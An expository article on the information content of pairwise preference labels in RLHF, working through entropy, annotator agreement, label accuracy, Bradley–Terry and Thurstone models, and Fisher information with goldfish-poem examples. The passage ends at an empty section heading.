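# How much information one pairwise preference label carries when annotators are noisy

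## What a preference label records and how its information is measured

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on human judgments of their outputs. Usually, an annotator reads two outputs written for the same request and picks the better one. A preference label records that pick. Developers collect many labels, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model until its outputs score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The information each label carries can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. A label has only two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit.

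### From two outputs to a reward model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two poems written by two commercial chatbots in February 2025 for the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish". One is in rhyming couplets, and the other is looser and mentions the goldfish's three-second memory. If an annotator prefers the couplets, the developer stores one row containing the prompt, the two poems and a 1, where a 0 would have meant the other poem. The row does not record the annotator's reasons or the strength of the preference. Some interfaces do ask about strength (Anthropic's early ones used an eight-point scale), but according to Lambert almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

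The row then helps to fit a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to score outputs. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) set out the standard recipe in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. The reward model scores each poem. The Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices depend on scores, turns the gap between the two scores (the reward difference, d) into a predicted probability that an annotator picks the first poem. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual pick. With logarithms to base 2, a reward model that gave the couplets a 70 percent probability incurs a penalty of −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 for this row. If the annotator had picked the other poem, the penalty would have been −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the total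 penalty over the whole collection. No single label determines a score, because the same parameters score every output.

The modern form of the procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The robot or game player learned to maximise a reward function fitted to these choices, while the contractors compared new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had written a scoring formula, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in under an hour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that comparisons are still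 the typical format.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because, in their experience, people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They also ran an experiment on the two formats, in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the annotator, and they fitted the reward function either to comparisons or to the true totals. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on Atari. Because a program's scores have no human inconsistency in them, this result is evidence about how easy the data are to fit and doesn't test the claim about people.

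Three years earlier, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) had reported seven experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker either gave numbers (the age of a person in a photograph, the pitch of a piano note, the area of a circle) or said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors or, in the two tasks with no known answer, disagreements between workers. Direct comparisons were less noisy and took less time. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports different error percentages but also finds fewer errors in direct comparisons. Shah and colleagues argue that people who compare two items do not score each one and subtract, but make a different judgment with different errors. That would explain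 how direct comparisons can be less noisy even though anyone with two scores can work out the comparison.

The belief is older than any of these experiments. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2014 that comparisons already had a reputation for being easier or faster to make, and cited earlier work for it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* cites publications from 2003 and 2005 for the related claim that people do not compare by scoring first. The support described here dates from the mid-2010s and comes mostly from non-experts judging things like circles, photographs and short clips. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) still repeats that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than scores, and credits the point to earlier alignment methods. None of the experiments described here tested whether the belief holds for a specialist reading two long technical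 answers.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty of an outcome, in bits. For a two-way outcome with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of H(0.5) = 1 bit. The entropy is 0.88 bits for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, 0.47 bits for one that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and 0 bits for a two-headed coin.

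Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The goldfish poems can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The choice probability p is the chance that an annotator drawn from the pool prefers the first output, here the couplets. The developer thinks it equally likely that the couplets are a clear favourite (p = 0.9) or that the pool is evenly split (p = 0.5). Before seeing a label, the developer therefore has one bit of uncertainty about which case holds.

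The label favours the couplets with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If it does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the clear-favourite case to 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, and the developer's remaining uncertainty is H(0.64) = 0.94 bits. If the label favours the other poem, that probability drops to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.65 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.85 bits. The developer started with one bit of uncertainty, so the label removes 0.15 bits on average.

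A second, usually easier way to calculate the same figure starts from the label instead of from what the developer wants to know. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) use it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Before the label arrives, its entropy is H(0.7) = 0.88 bits. If the developer already knew which case held, the label would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits in one case and 1 bit in the other, or 0.73 bits on average. Subtracting 0.73 from 0.88 again gives 0.15 bits. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes this quantity as the uncertainty about the response minus the response noise that would remain if the unknown were known. The calculation is easier because a label has only two values, while a reward model may have billions of parameters, and measuring uncertainty over all of them is infeasible.

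### Informative about what?

Mutual information is measured between two quantities, and a preference label is one of them. In work on preference data, the other may be the correct answer (where one is assumed to exist), the reward difference, or the vote another expert would cast on the same pair. These quantities differ, though this often gets little mention.

These measures give different numbers of bits for the same label. Suppose a developer knows only that the choice probability p of a pair is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1, each equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each probability corresponds to one reward difference d, so learning d is equivalent to learning p. Assume also that the correct answer is the output most of the annotator pool prefers, and that annotators vote independently.

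| What the developer wants to know | Calculation | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| The reward difference | 1 minus the average of H(0.9) and H(0.6) | 0.28 |
| The correct answer | the label matches it 75 percent of the time: 1 − H(0.75) | 0.19 |
| Another expert's vote | two annotators agree 67 percent of the time: 1 − H(0.67) | 0.09 |

A label carries the most information about the reward difference, because that difference includes both the direction of the preference and its size. It carries the least about another expert's vote, because that vote has its own noise, which the first label cannot predict.

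Which row matters depends on the task. If one of two proofs contains a mistake, there is a correct answer, so the second row is the natural choice. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses this target. It assumes that each pair has a hidden ground-truth label, which even human preferences only approximate. For two poems, it is hard to say what the hidden label would be. Halpern and colleagues object to the assumption more generally. They argue that treating conflicting labels as noisy readings of one truth makes annotators interchangeable, when the conflict may come from differences in what people value. They start instead from the share of a population that prefers one response to the other, and treat each label as a draw from that population. On that view, the other expert's vote is the safest target, because it doesn't assume a correct answer and anyone can check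 it by asking a second expert.

The reward difference is closest to what a reward model needs, but researchers who choose which questions to ask people often measure information about the whole reward function. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes the standard method as maximising the mutual information between the answer and all the reward function's parameters together. A label on the goldfish poems also shifts the scores of other poems, and this quantity includes that information. However, it can also include information that isn't useful. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about predictions, so a label may provide a lot of information about the parameters but little about the scores of the outputs a developer cares about.

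How much information a choice carries can depend heavily on what the information is about, as a perception experiment shows. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who picked which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so it was known which bar was closer and by how much (the gap). One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Each gap size occurred equally often in both directions, so a choice taken alone was equally likely to go either way, whatever the size. Response times carried 0.035 bits per trial about the size of the gap, but a label stored as 0 or 1 doesn't record them.

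### Unpredictable labels

The pairs that are hardest to call do not necessarily yield the most informative labels, because a label can have high entropy and carry no information about the choice probability. Suppose the developer has already polled a hundred experts on the goldfish poems, found fifty on each side, and is confident that the pool is evenly split. The next expert's label is as unpredictable as a label can be, so its entropy is exactly one bit. But that entire bit is response noise, because the developer already knows the choice probability and cannot use the label to better predict the vote after it.

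In the four-case example above, the label also had an entropy of one bit, and there it carried 0.28 bits about the reward difference. The two labels are equally unpredictable, but in one case the unpredictability comes from the developer's ignorance of the pair, and in the other it comes from disagreement that the developer already knew about. Houlsby and colleagues warn against maximum entropy sampling, an older rule for choosing questions, for this reason. The rule picks the question with the least predictable answer, and in simple demonstrations it repeatedly picks the noisiest ones.

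An even split may mean that the two outputs are equally good or that the annotators could not see the difference, and the votes alone do not show which. Xing models annotators with limited attention by multiplying the reward difference by an attention factor before it affects their choice. When the factor is zero and nothing else tilts the choice, the label is a fair coin flip, with one bit of entropy and no information about the reward difference, however large that difference is. This could happen when one of two fluent answers has a serious error that nobody spots. When the factor is near zero, the information grows with its square, so halving an already low level of attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

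### What the developer already has

A preference label's information is what the annotator's choice adds for someone who has already read both outputs. It excludes the text of the outputs, which takes up about 4,800 bits for two poems of about 300 characters each, stored at eight bits a character. Dumoulin and colleagues model the creation of a preference dataset as two separate draws, first of a pair of outputs and then of an annotator's choice given that pair. Developers commonly sample both outputs from the language model they are about to train, and can generate as many more as they like without paying an annotator.

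*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an example of feedback that adds no information by this test. A learner estimates the centre of a bell curve from numbers drawn from it. Each number also has a quality label, plus or minus, that depends on the sign of a reward. The reward is positive everywhere, so every label is a plus and the learner is no better off than with the numbers alone. Comparisons of the same numbers do help, because the reward is highest at the centre. A preference for one number over another therefore shows that the centre is on the preferred number's side of the midpoint between them.

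The same accounting applies to anything else the developer has learned, including earlier labels. If the developer knows that this pool of annotators nearly always prefers couplets, they could mostly have predicted a label in favour of couplets from the texts. In the four-case example, the first label carries 0.28 bits about the reward difference, but a second annotator's label on the same pair adds only 0.19 bits. The 0.09-bit difference is the mutual information between the two labels, which the first label had already supplied.

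## One bit at most, and what random annotator error takes away

The one-bit limit on a preference label follows from the shape of its entropy curve. Let w be the developer's probability, before seeing the label, that the first output will win. The label's entropy, H(w), has slope log₂((1 − w)/w), which is positive when w is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. The entropy therefore has a single peak at w = 0.5, where it equals one bit.

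A pairwise label carries at most one bit of information, because mutual information is the label's entropy, which is at most one bit, minus the response noise, which is never negative. This limit applies whether the developer wants to know which of two proofs is correct or the values of all the parameters in a reward model.

A batch of labels carries at most one bit per label. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten poems, so if all are equally likely at the start, finding the right one takes log₂ 3,628,800 = 21.8 bits. Even an annotator who never makes a mistake has to supply at least 22 labels, however the developer chooses the pairs.

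Many comparisons carry less than one bit even without annotator error. Suppose a developer compares a strong language model with a weak one, and the strong model's output wins 90 percent of the time. Each label then carries at most H(0.9) = 0.47 bits on average. A win for the strong model supplies only 0.15 bits, and a loss supplies 3.3 bits but happens only one time in ten. If the strong model wins 99 percent of the time, the limit drops to 0.08 bits. Shuffling the order in which the annotator sees the outputs doesn't help, because the developer still knows which model wrote which.

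### Random error as a noisy channel

The simplest model of annotator error is the binary symmetric channel from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which noise flips a transmitted 0 or 1 with a fixed probability. For preference labels, the input is the correct answer and the output is the annotator's label. Each label is correct with the same probability q, called the label accuracy, and wrong with probability 1 − q.

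If either output is equally likely to be the correct answer, the label is also equally likely to go either way, and its entropy is one bit. If the developer already knew the correct answer, the only remaining uncertainty would be whether the annotator got it right, which is H(q) bits. The label therefore carries

1 − H(q) bits

about the correct answer.

Random annotator error removes more information than the error rate suggests. If annotators get 10 percent of labels wrong, each label carries only 1 − H(0.9), or about 0.53 bits. The developer doesn't know which labels are wrong, and identifying them in a large batch would take about 0.47 bits per label. Counting correct labels would credit an annotator who flips a coin with half a bit per label, when those labels carry no information.

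A noisy label carries even less information when the winner is predictable. Suppose the strong model's output is the better one with probability 0.9, and the annotator is right 90 percent of the time. A label favouring the weak model is then equally likely to be right or wrong, because each case has probability 0.09. On average, a label for this pair carries 0.21 bits about which output is better, compared with 0.53 for an evenly matched pair.

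### From agreement to accuracy to bits

Measuring q directly requires an answer key, which developers seldom have. They can measure the agreement rate a by giving the same pairs to two annotators. Suppose both annotators have accuracy q and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a = q² + (1 − q)².

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives 2a − 1 = (2q − 1)². Solving for q, and assuming that annotators do better than a coin, gives

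q = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The assumption is necessary because agreement alone can't separate good annotators from bad ones. Two annotators who are always wrong agree perfectly.

If two annotators agree on 70 percent of pairs, then 2a − 1 is 0.40, its square root is 0.632, and each annotator is right with probability q = 0.816. Both are then right on 66.6 percent of pairs and both wrong on 3.4 percent, which gives the 70 percent agreement. A single label carries 1 − H(0.816) = 0.31 bits about the correct answer, but only 1 − H(0.70) = 0.12 bits about another expert's vote, which it matches 70 percent of the time.

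The same calculation at three agreement rates gives:

| Agreement rate | Label accuracy | Bits about the correct answer | Bits about another expert's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.724 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 70 percent | 0.816 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 80 percent | 0.887 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Accuracy is higher than agreement in every row because two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. A reward model can therefore score higher than the experts' agreement rate. If experts agree 70 percent of the time, a reward model that always picked the correct answer would match 82 percent of their labels.

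Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a more general formula that leads to the same conversion. A rule that is wrong on a share R of cases disagrees with noisy labels at the rate η + R(1 − 2η), where η is the labels' error rate, here 1 − q. A second annotator with the same accuracy is a rule with R = η, so the two annotators disagree at the rate 2q(1 − q), which is 1 − a.

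### Why information falls faster than accuracy

When agreement falls from 80 to 60 percent, label accuracy drops by less than a fifth, from 0.887 to 0.724, but the information about the correct answer drops by 70 percent. This is partly because a coin flip already has an accuracy of 0.5, so only the excess over 0.5 is informative. The rest of the drop comes from the entropy curve being flat at its peak. A label with an accuracy of 0.55 moves the developer from even odds to 55 percent one way or the other, which leaves H(0.55) = 0.993 bits of uncertainty and removes only 0.007 bits. At an accuracy of 0.60, the excess is twice as large and the label removes 0.029 bits, four times as much.

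Near q = 0.5 the information follows the square of 2q − 1:

1 − H(q) ≈ 0.72 × (2q − 1)²,

where 0.72 is 1/(2 ln 2). Since (2q − 1)² equals 2a − 1, a developer can estimate the bits about the correct answer straight from the agreement rate, as 0.72 × (2a − 1). The shortcut gives 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 bits for the three rows of the table, a little under the exact figures.

For information about another expert's vote, a replaces q, and the approximation becomes 0.72 × (2a − 1)². Because both votes are noisy, (2a − 1)² equals (2q − 1)⁴. A drop in agreement from 80 to 60 percent therefore cuts the information about another expert's vote by a factor of nearly ten, but cuts the information about the correct answer by a factor of only about three.

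### How many extra labels make up for the errors

The same square determines how many more labels a learner needs when some are wrong. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) considered a learner who has a finite list of yes/no rules, one of them correct, and sees examples whose labels are independently wrong at a fixed rate below one half. For preferences, each example is a pair of outputs, and each rule predicts which output is better.

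Without errors, the learner can discard every rule that contradicts a label. With errors, even the correct rule contradicts some labels, so Angluin and Laird have the learner pick the rule with the fewest contradictions. The correct rule contradicts a fraction 1 − q of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a fraction e of pairs contradicts (1 − q) + e(2q − 1). Annotator error therefore narrows the gap between the two rules from e to e(2q − 1). At 70 percent agreement, the correct rule contradicts 18.4 percent of labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10 percent of pairs contradicts 24.7 percent. The gap is 6.3 percentage points, compared with 10 without errors.

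The sampling error in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A gap 0.632 times as wide therefore takes 1/0.632², or 2.5, times as many labels to detect. In the form that Diochnos gives, the theorem says that

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(2q − 1)²)

labels are enough, where N is the number of rules on the list. With that many labels, the rule with the fewest contradictions is wrong on less than a share e of pairs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner doesn't need to know q exactly, since a lower bound above 0.5 will do.

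The part of the formula that depends on annotator error is 1/(2q − 1)², which equals 1/(2a − 1). It is 5 at 60 percent agreement, 2.5 at 70 percent and 1.7 at 80 percent. By this measure, one label from annotators who agree 80 percent of the time is worth three from annotators who agree 60 percent of the time. The bits in the table give nearly the same ratio, 3.3 to one.

The theorem shows that this many labels are enough, but a better method might need fewer. Laird found a tighter bound, in which the number of labels grows with 1/e instead of 1/e². In general, though, annotator error unavoidably increases the number of labels needed. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that for sufficiently rich sets of rules, even a learner with quantum data needs a number of examples that grows at least as 1/(2q − 1)². The same lower bound applies to an ordinary learner,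 because a quantum learner could measure its data to get ordinary noisy labels.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same model of error to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It assumes that each label is flipped with a fixed probability and corrects the training penalty accordingly. With a flip rate of 0.184, the corrected penalty is 1.29 times the penalty for the recorded label minus 0.29 times the penalty for the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, this equals the penalty for the true label. The correction makes individual labels count for more in both directions, so the result varies more from sample to sample.

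For a simplified class of language models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of labels and ε is the flip rate. To keep that bound fixed as ε rises, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², as in Angluin and Laird's rule.

However, their flip rate isn't quite 1 − q, because they start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators already split on close pairs, and add the flips on top. If 70 percent of annotators would prefer the first poem and a tenth of labels are then flipped, 66 percent of the labels favour it. Both sources contribute to disagreement between two annotators, and they can't be separated using the agreement rate alone.

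*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the flip rate for most real annotation between 0.05 and 0.2. If flips were the only source of disagreement, annotators would agree on 68 to 90 percent of pairs at those rates. An agreement rate of 60 percent would require a flip rate of 0.28, so either the range is too low for such annotators or some of their disagreement has another cause.

### What the conversion assumes

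The conversion from agreement to accuracy assumes that annotators are equally likely to mislabel every pair. Diochnos points out that human experts may find some cases harder to label than others. Two annotators would also agree on 70 percent of pairs if 40 percent were obvious and they guessed at random on the rest, but the average label accuracy would then be 0.70 instead of 0.82.

Extra labels can also fail to compensate for noise when the error rate differs between kinds of case. Angluin and Laird give an example in which one kind makes up 10 percent of the examples and is mislabeled 60 percent of the time, while the other is mislabeled 48 percent of the time. The average error rate is 49.2 percent, still below half, yet the rule expected to contradict the fewest labels is wrong about the first kind. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because most labels on those cases are wrong.

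The formula also holds only if annotators make their errors independently. If both tend to pick the longer answer when unsure, they agree more often without being right more often, and the formula overstates their accuracy.

The formula also assumes that the two annotators are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ, 2a − 1 is the product of their separate values of 2q − 1. An agreement rate of 70 percent could come from one annotator with an accuracy of 0.95 and another with 0.72. Their labels would carry 0.71 and 0.15 bits about the correct answer, an average of 0.43 bits instead of the 0.31 bits calculated by assuming equal accuracy.

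Finally, the 0.31-bit figure assumes that the comparison has a correct answer, and for two poems there may not be one. The figure of 0.12 bits about another expert's vote requires only the agreement rate and labels that favour the first and second output equally often, which a developer can arrange by randomising the order. It also holds when experts make the same mistakes, since a shared mistake still helps to predict the second expert's vote.

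## What a label says about the size of a difference under the Bradley–Terry model

A single error rate for every pair is unrealistic. Nearly all annotators would prefer a competent goldfish poem to a page of typing errors, while two competent poems may split them evenly. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the choice probability depend on the reward difference:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

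A reward difference of 0 gives a choice probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Annotators therefore disagree more often when the rewards are closer.

### Two noisy impressions

People who compare the same two items repeatedly don't always pick the same one. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that the impression an item makes varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The choice reverses more often when the typical values are close together relative to the size of the fluctuations. His examples included handwriting specimens, children's drawings and weights.

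Thurstone assumed the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In his simplest version, Case V, they are equally large for every item, and the share of votes determines the distance between two items. A 70 percent share corresponds to a distance of 0.74 times the standard deviation of one item's fluctuations.

The Bradley–Terry model comes from the same picture with a different bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set up RLHF this way. Suppose two outputs have qualities u₁ and u₂, and each impression is the quality plus independent Gumbel noise. Write π₁ for e^(u₁) and π₂ for e^(u₂). The impression of the second output falls below a value x with probability exp(−π₂e^(−x)). Multiplying this by the probability density of the first output's impression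 at x, and adding up over all x, gives the chance that the first output wins:

p = ∫ exp(−π₂e^(−x)) × π₁e^(−x) exp(−π₁e^(−x)) dx = π₁/(π₁ + π₂).

Dividing top and bottom by π₁ turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−d)), with d = u₁ − u₂.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the π₁/(π₁ + π₂) form in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had used it for chess players in 1928. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects this derivation and many others. One starts from Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. Each option then has a fixed weight, and people choose it in proportion to that weight, so odds multiply. If annotators prefer poem A to poem B at 2 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1.

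Whether the noise is normal or Gumbel depends on how impressions form. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument that treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of those stimuli, the noise is normal and Thurstone's model follows, whereas if it is their maximum, the noise is Gumbel and the Bradley–Terry model follows. Nobody knows which better describes someone reading two poems, but the two models usually fit data very similarly. Houlsby and colleagues used normal noise for preferences, while reward models typically use the logistic form.

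The reward difference measures the quality gap in units of the annotators' noise. If the quality gap and the noise both double, the choice probability stays the same. A reward difference of 1 among hurried annotators may therefore reflect a larger quality gap than a difference of 1 among careful ones.

### Bits about the reward difference

When the outputs appear in random order, a label carries 1 − H(p) bits, averaged over the pairs, as in the four-case example. This amount depends on how widely the reward differences vary.

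For the next table, we assume that reward differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0. The agreement column is the average of p² + (1 − p)², the chance that two independent annotators give the same label.

| Standard deviation of d | Expected agreement | Bits about d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 percent | 0.14 |
| 2 | 70 percent | 0.33 |
| 3 | 77 percent | 0.48 |
| 4 | 82 percent | 0.58 |

With a standard deviation of 2, a label matches the pool's majority 78 percent of the time. This is lower than the 82 percent calculated earlier for the same agreement rate, because errors now cluster on close pairs. Of the 0.33 bits, about 0.24 concern which output the pool prefers.

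The remaining 0.1 bits are about the size of the difference. Only someone who knows the direction can use them, for the same reason as in the rotated-bar experiment. Once the developer knows that the pool tends to prefer the couplets, a label for the couplets is weak evidence that the difference is large, and a label against them is stronger evidence that it is small.

### Bounds from the agreement rate

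A developer can measure the agreement rate but rarely knows how the reward differences are distributed. Even so, the agreement rate alone limits the information a label carries to a fairly narrow range.

Let x = (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a pair that splits annotators evenly and 1 for a pair on which they are unanimous. Two annotators agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + x)/2. If a is the average agreement rate, the average of x over all pairs is therefore 2a − 1, regardless of how difficulty varies between pairs.

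The information a label carries on one pair can also be written in terms of x:

1 − H(p) = (x + x²/6 + x³/15 + …)/(2 ln 2),

where the k-th term in the brackets is x^k/(k(2k − 1)). Every coefficient is positive, so the curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as x grows. It rises from 0 bits at x = 0 to 1 bit at x = 1.

Because the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average, information is lowest when every pair has the same x, 2a − 1. All pairs are then equally hard, and each label carries 1 − H(q) bits, as in a binary symmetric channel.

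A convex curve also never rises above the straight line joining its ends. Here that line is x, so a label carries at most x bits, and the average can't exceed 2a − 1. The average reaches this limit only if x is 0 or 1 for every pair, meaning that annotators are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest.

A label therefore carries 0.15 to 0.20 bits at 60 percent agreement, 0.31 to 0.40 bits at 70 percent, and 0.49 to 0.60 bits at 80 percent. The normal distribution in the table gives 0.33 bits at 70 percent, near the bottom of the range, because on many of its pairs annotators neither split almost evenly nor almost all agree.

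The upper bound, 2a − 1, equals chance-corrected agreement. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, so 70 percent agreement is 20 of the possible 50 points above chance, or 0.40. A chance-corrected agreement of 0.40 therefore means an upper bound of 0.40 bits per label.

Both bounds apply to information about the choice probability in any pool, as long as annotators vote independently and labels favour the first and second output equally often. They don't rely on the logistic curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous pair would need an infinite reward difference, so the information in a label can approach the upper bound but never reach it.

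### Why noise reveals magnitude

If annotators always picked the better poem, they would choose it whether it was slightly or vastly better, and a thousand votes on the same pair would give no more information than one. Comparing ten poems with each other would give a ranking but not the size of the gaps, because any scores in the right order would fit the labels perfectly.

If all ten votes on a pair favour the couplets, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives an infinite d, because the likelihood of the votes, p¹⁰, keeps rising as d grows. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to find the comparisons whose fitted probabilities go to 0 or 1 in this way. They credit L. R. Ford (1957) with the condition that the estimates are finite if and only if the items cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every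 comparison against the other.

When annotators are noisy, how often the weaker output wins depends on the size of the gap. Inverting the model gives

d = ln(p/(1 − p)),

so a 70 percent share of the votes corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85, and an 80 percent share to 1.39.

However, measuring a share takes far more votes than finding the favourite. If 70 percent of the pool prefers the couplets, most of 15 votes will favour them with probability 0.95. Distinguishing a choice probability of 0.7 from one of 0.8, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, takes about 200 votes on that pair. With 200 votes, the developer expects 140 for the couplets in one case and 160 in the other, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 5.7. A cut-off at about 151 is roughly 1.65 standard deviations from each, so the count has a 5 percent chance of falling on the wrong side in either case. If both cases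 are equally likely beforehand, the first vote carries only 0.01 bits about which is true.

### Pooling votes across pairs

Ten poems make 45 pairs, so 200 votes on each pair would be 9,000 votes. A reward model avoids this by giving each output a score and fitting all the scores together. For ten poems, the Bradley–Terry model has only nine scores to estimate, since only differences matter and one score can be set to zero. Treating the pairs as unrelated would mean estimating 45 choice probabilities.

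*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of a product. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but version 3 did better than version 4 against both of the other versions. Against version 2, for example, version 3 won 27 percent of its comparisons and version 4 won 19 percent. Under the fitted scores, tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4 about 62 percent of the time.

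Bradley also checked whether four scores could reproduce the vote shares in the five pairs that tasters did compare. The measure of misfit was 2.02, close to the average of about 2 expected from chance alone, so the data gave no reason to doubt the model.

A reward model also has to score outputs that no annotator has seen. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) treats the model's last layer as a set of weights on features of the output, so the reward difference for a pair is the weighted sum of the differences in their features. Suppose one feature is whether a poem rhymes. One vote on each of 200 pairs that differ only in rhyme then gives as much information about the reward difference due to rhyme as 200 votes on one such pair, provided rhyme adds the same amount to the reward in every pair.

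Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of pooling in a simulation. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10 and used a preference curve with two humps to simulate one choice for each pair. A small neural network trained on these choices recovered the curve's shape, including how much higher one part was than another, even though almost no pair occurred twice. They also proved that if choices follow Luce's rule and every pair has some chance of appearing, the best possible reward function equals the logarithm of the annotator's preference curve, up to a constant.

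Pooling works only if one score per output can account for all the comparisons. The log-odds must then sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, because each is a difference between two scores. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the pool prefers the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. Each step has log-odds of 0.69, so the loop sums to 2.08, which no set of scores can reproduce. A reward model does best by scoring all three equally and predicting an even split. Its average penalty is then 0.08 bits per label higher than it would be with the true probabilities, and more labels won't reduce this excess.

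Pooling also requires features that capture what annotators respond to. In the same example, if the reward model's only input is a feature that the first and third responses share, it must score them equally, even though the pooled labels favor the third response two times out of three. Richer features remove this error, but Dong and colleagues show that they can also expose more loops that no single score fits. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, features of intermediate richness often gave the best fit overall.

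### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely labels can pin down a number, here the reward difference. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

p(1 − p)

per label. After n votes on one pair, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). With 100 votes, the standard error is 0.20 if the pool is evenly split, 0.33 if the choice probability is 0.9, and 1.0 if it is 0.99. Thurstone had already warned that vote shares of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable and proposed weighting them differently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote on a pair with a share of 0.55 has 25 times the Fisher information of a vote on a pair with a share of 0.99.

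Fisher information peaks at p = 0.5, which seems to contradict the earlier point that a label on a pair known to be even carries no information. The two are consistent because Fisher information doesn't depend on what the developer already knows. It describes how strongly a label bears on d, and the bits gained also depend on how much uncertainty about d there is to remove. If v is the variance of the developer's uncertainty about d, and v is small, a label carries about

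0.72 × p(1 − p) × v bits.

When the developer knows d exactly, v is zero and a label carries no information, even at p = 0.5. If the developer's only evidence is a hundred votes split fifty-fifty, the estimate of d has a standard error of 0.20, so v is 0.04 and the next vote carries about 0.007 bits.

Shen and colleagues show that, for a whole reward model, each label contributes p(1 − p) multiplied by a matrix built from the differences between the two outputs' features. A pair can therefore have the highest possible p(1 − p) and still contribute nothing. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* gives the extreme case of two identical alternatives. Annotators would split evenly, but the comparison carries no information because the features don't differ. By contrast, a label on two very different poems with equal scores can help to estimate how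 annotators trade off rhyme against humour, unless earlier labels have already established that.

A different pair is best if the developer wants to estimate d to within a given percentage. A standard error of 10 percent of d takes about 660 votes at a choice probability of 0.7, about 230 at 0.92, which is near the minimum, and about 480 at 0.99. More votes are needed when the choice is closer to even because d is small relative to the noise, and when it is closer to unanimous because very few votes go to the less preferred option.

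### If choices are not logistic

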